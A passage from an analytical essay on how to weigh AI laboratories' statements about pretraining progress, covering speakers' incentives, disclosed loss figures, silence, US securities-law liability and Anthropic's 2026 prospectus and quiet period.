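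Nearly every position in this debate benefits somebody, often the people who hold it. That doesn't show that they are insincere, because people choose their companies and strategies partly according to what they believe. Sutskever may have founded a research company because he already doubted that pretraining would keep improving models, in which case his interest followed from his opinion. But his sincerity would be only weak evidence that he was right.

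Developers' statements are stronger evidence when people with opposite interests agree. For example, the GPT-4.5 team and Google's Sebastian Borgeaud, whose companies benefit from faith in large training runs, broadly agreed on the limits of data with Sutskever, who benefits from doubt about such runs. Their agreement is better evidence that good text was becoming scarce than any one of their statements alone. It isn't conclusive, because researchers in a small field influence one another, and Amodei and Jeff Dean were less worried.

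### Admissions, figures and silence

An admission against the speaker's interest is strong evidence because the speaker is unlikely to make it if it is false. But whether an admission is against the speaker's interest depends on its timing. OpenAI admitted to slow years only when it had better models to announce, so its admission is weaker evidence than it would have been in mid-2025.

Figures that others can test, such as DeepSeek's scores for V4-Pro or Microsoft's loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, are useful evidence whatever the speaker's motives. Rivals can't test a multiple without a total, like xAI's, so it is weaker evidence.

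A disclosure that could harm the developer commercially, such as OpenAI's chart of its losses, is harder to judge as evidence. Hindustan Times says frontier laboratories usually guard such data closely as trade secrets. But thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin, who thought the figures couldn't be very commercially sensitive because OpenAI chose to publish them.

If OpenAI gave up a lot by publishing the chart, that is good evidence that it had some serious purpose, but it doesn't prove that the figures are accurate. An invented chart would have given away less, because false figures would mislead competitors instead of helping them. The better reason to believe the figures is that many people could expose false ones. Hundreds of employees have presumably seen the real losses, Microsoft has run a model on the same test, and OpenAI has promised to let in embedded evaluators. OpenAI also had something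 to gain from the chart, which ends with a steep improvement. According to Yeni Şafak, the company was planning its own stock market listing for 2027.

The timing of a disclosure matters for the same reason. A chart published in December 2025 would have ended with GPT-5.2, which was hardly better than GPT-4. It would have been just as accurate but looked far worse, and OpenAI didn't publish the figures then. Readers of any company's disclosure can ask what it would have shown a year earlier.

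Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that if sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, buyers should assume the worst about any seller who doesn't. The best sellers then disclose, which makes the rest look worse, and so on until nearly everyone has disclosed. The argument fails if disclosure is expensive, because a seller with good results may also prefer to keep quiet. Disclosing pretraining loss was expensive until November 2026, so a laboratory's silence about it revealed very little. Now that OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have published figures, the silence of Google, Meta and xAI is somewhat more informative, but it is still weak evidence because they may just dislike the measure.

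Silence about a particular project can be stronger evidence than silence in general. Meta would have been more likely to stop mentioning Behemoth if the model had disappointed than if it had succeeded, though the cost of running it would also explain the silence.

A speaker's access to the results matters as much as their motive. Someone who can't see the results would say the same thing whether they were good or bad, so the statement is almost no evidence, however honest the speaker is. Sutskever couldn't see Google's results when he talked about its pretraining in 2025. When xAI's Jimmy Ba and Anthropic's McCandlish compared their companies with rivals, they could see only their own companies' results. Former employees may be freer to speak, but their knowledge of pretraining goes out of date within a year or so.

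### What American law punishes

Some statements carry legal risk under American securities law if they are false, which can make them stronger evidence. The main anti-fraud rule, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, prohibits false or misleading statements of important facts in connection with buying or selling shares. It applies to both private and listed companies. But an investor has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and shareholders of a listed company can sue together far more easily than the few investors in a private one.

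Courts treat vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, as something a reasonable investor wouldn't rely on. "No walls in sight!" and "there is no wall" would probably both count. Amodei's remark in 2024 that he had seen no evidence of a mysterious slowdown is closer to a statement of fact, because it describes what he had seen. The Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* (2015) that even a sincere opinion in a share-offering document can be misleading if it leaves out important facts about what the company knew.

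Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a listed company is generally not liable for a forecast or other forward-looking statement if the company labels it as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings, or if investors who sue can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. Pichai and Nadella could therefore talk about the future of scaling with little legal risk, provided they or their companies took ordinary care. The Act's protection doesn't cover initial public offerings, but judges have developed a similar one for forecasts with specific warnings.

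Together, these laws punish a false number much more severely than a false impression. A careful lawyer would therefore prefer that an executive call progress "great" rather than give a loss to three decimal places. The law does little to make optimistic remarks more reliable, but it adds weight to the few figures that listed companies publish, such as Microsoft's 0.819.

A company that sells shares to the public for the first time faces a much stricter rule. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over an important false statement or omission in the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has almost no defence, and its directors and banks have to show that they checked the contents with reasonable care. The claim that Claude contributed over 90% of new code therefore deserves more trust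 than it would in a blog post. But the outside check may have been weaker than usual. In The Korea Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026), people close to Anthropic's listing complain of late financial projections, rushed approvals of documents and, at some banks, a limit of four bankers on the deal.

Section 11 also makes an admission in a prospectus weaker evidence than one in an interview. Anthropic's prospectus has about 94 pages of risk factors, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. There the company warns, "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates", though elsewhere in the prospectus it claims "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history". Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*,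 reports that the risk factors even include Amodei's reputation. A chief executive who volunteered such doubts in an interview would be speaking against the company's interest, but every warning in a prospectus protects the company from lawsuits, so a long list of them is little evidence of which ones it takes seriously.

### Anthropic's prospectus and its quiet period

Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) made two claims about how the listing limited what Anthropic could say. Both are worth checking because they affect how to read Anthropic's statements from the autumn of 2026.

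Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, when Anthropic was already preparing to go public. thezvi quotes the prospectus, in which Anthropic told investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would do the rest only if the whole industry did.

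Other reports support the substance of his quotation but don't confirm its exact wording. Dagens PS, drawing on a Reuters account of an earlier draft, says that Anthropic described a steady flow of overlapping model releases as part of its business. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, explaining that Amodei's call was mainly about future models that could fully automate AI research. Yeni Şafak quotes a warning in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

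The disclaimer has an ordinary legal purpose. During an offering, a company has to be careful about public statements outside the prospectus that might influence buyers. After Google's founders gave an interview to *Playboy* shortly before the company's 2004 listing, Google added the text to its prospectus. Anthropic first announced its plans under a rule that allows only basic facts, and disclosed little more than that it had submitted a confidential draft and hadn't set a price. Without the disclaimer, Amodei's essay could have led buyers to expect fewer models.

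Readers of the essay and buyers of the shares therefore got different impressions of Anthropic. The prospectus was better evidence of what the company planned in October, because it would have been liable for a mistake in it. But thezvi's conclusion that Anthropic wouldn't act alone held for only about a month. On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, whatever its competitors did. The date of that decision could matter legally, because if Anthropic made it before the listing on 19 November, buyers could ask why it wasn't in the prospectus.

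thezvi's second claim was that a quiet period until 14 December would probably stop Anthropic from publishing its pretraining losses. The date is right. After a first listing on an exchange, dealers have to provide buyers with the prospectus for 25 days, and 25 days from 19 November is 14 December. finanzen.at's *Circle Your Calendars* (2026) also singled out that day for Anthropic's shareholders. However, the rule doesn't forbid a company to speak. Lawyers advise restraint because the prospectus has to remain accurate while dealers are still handing it out, and because new written material might count as part of the sales effort.

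He also raised Section 11, arguing that if Anthropic had the loss figures, investors could ask why they weren't in the prospectus and then challenge every choice behind the numbers. This concern has some merit. A company doesn't have to include every internal measurement, but it does have to include important facts that the rules require or whose absence would make its other statements misleading. The legal risk grows when the shares trade below the offer price, because buyers then have losses to claim. Anthropic's shares were below that price by 24 November, according to headlines listed on finanzen.at.

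Kaplan published the losses on 4 December anyway, ten days before the period ended. thezvi had said that he didn't know how serious the risk was, and Anthropic's lawyers evidently found it acceptable. A company's silence around a listing can be weak evidence. If legal caution would have kept Anthropic quiet whether its losses were good or bad, a few weeks without a figure were no evidence about its pretraining. The figures are somewhat more credible because Anthropic published them when a mistake would have been unusually expensive.

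### Why insiders still deserve a hearing

Developers' interests and vague language are good reasons to discount what they say, but not to dismiss it. Only the people who trained these models had seen the losses, and several of them were right when many observers weren't. Amodei, Vinyals and Chen all expected pretraining to keep improving, and the losses at OpenAI and Anthropic fell further in 2026.

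Developers' record of correct optimistic predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because optimists about AI were right about most things in these years. An executive who always predicted progress would have been right as often without looking at any loss curves. The statements by Sutskever and unnamed OpenAI staff are stronger evidence because they were unwelcome and concerned a particular period, and loss figures published two years later showed a flat stretch in that period.

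Insiders have reputations to protect with people who can check their claims. A researcher who joins a laboratory because of its reported pretraining progress will see the internal curves within weeks, and will have friends at rival laboratories that tried to hire them. This limits how much companies can exaggerate when they compete for a few hundred such people. Large spending also gives some support to optimistic statements, since it would be odd to commit hundreds of billions of dollars to computing while privately expecting models to stop improving. But that spending also covers RL, experiments and serving customers, so it is much weaker evidence about pretraining in particular.

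Outsiders' inferences haven't been reliably better. Epoch AI was probably right about GPT-5's training compute, but commentators' estimates of Gemini 3's size differed severalfold. Vladimir Nesov cut one of his estimates by three-quarters after Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models.
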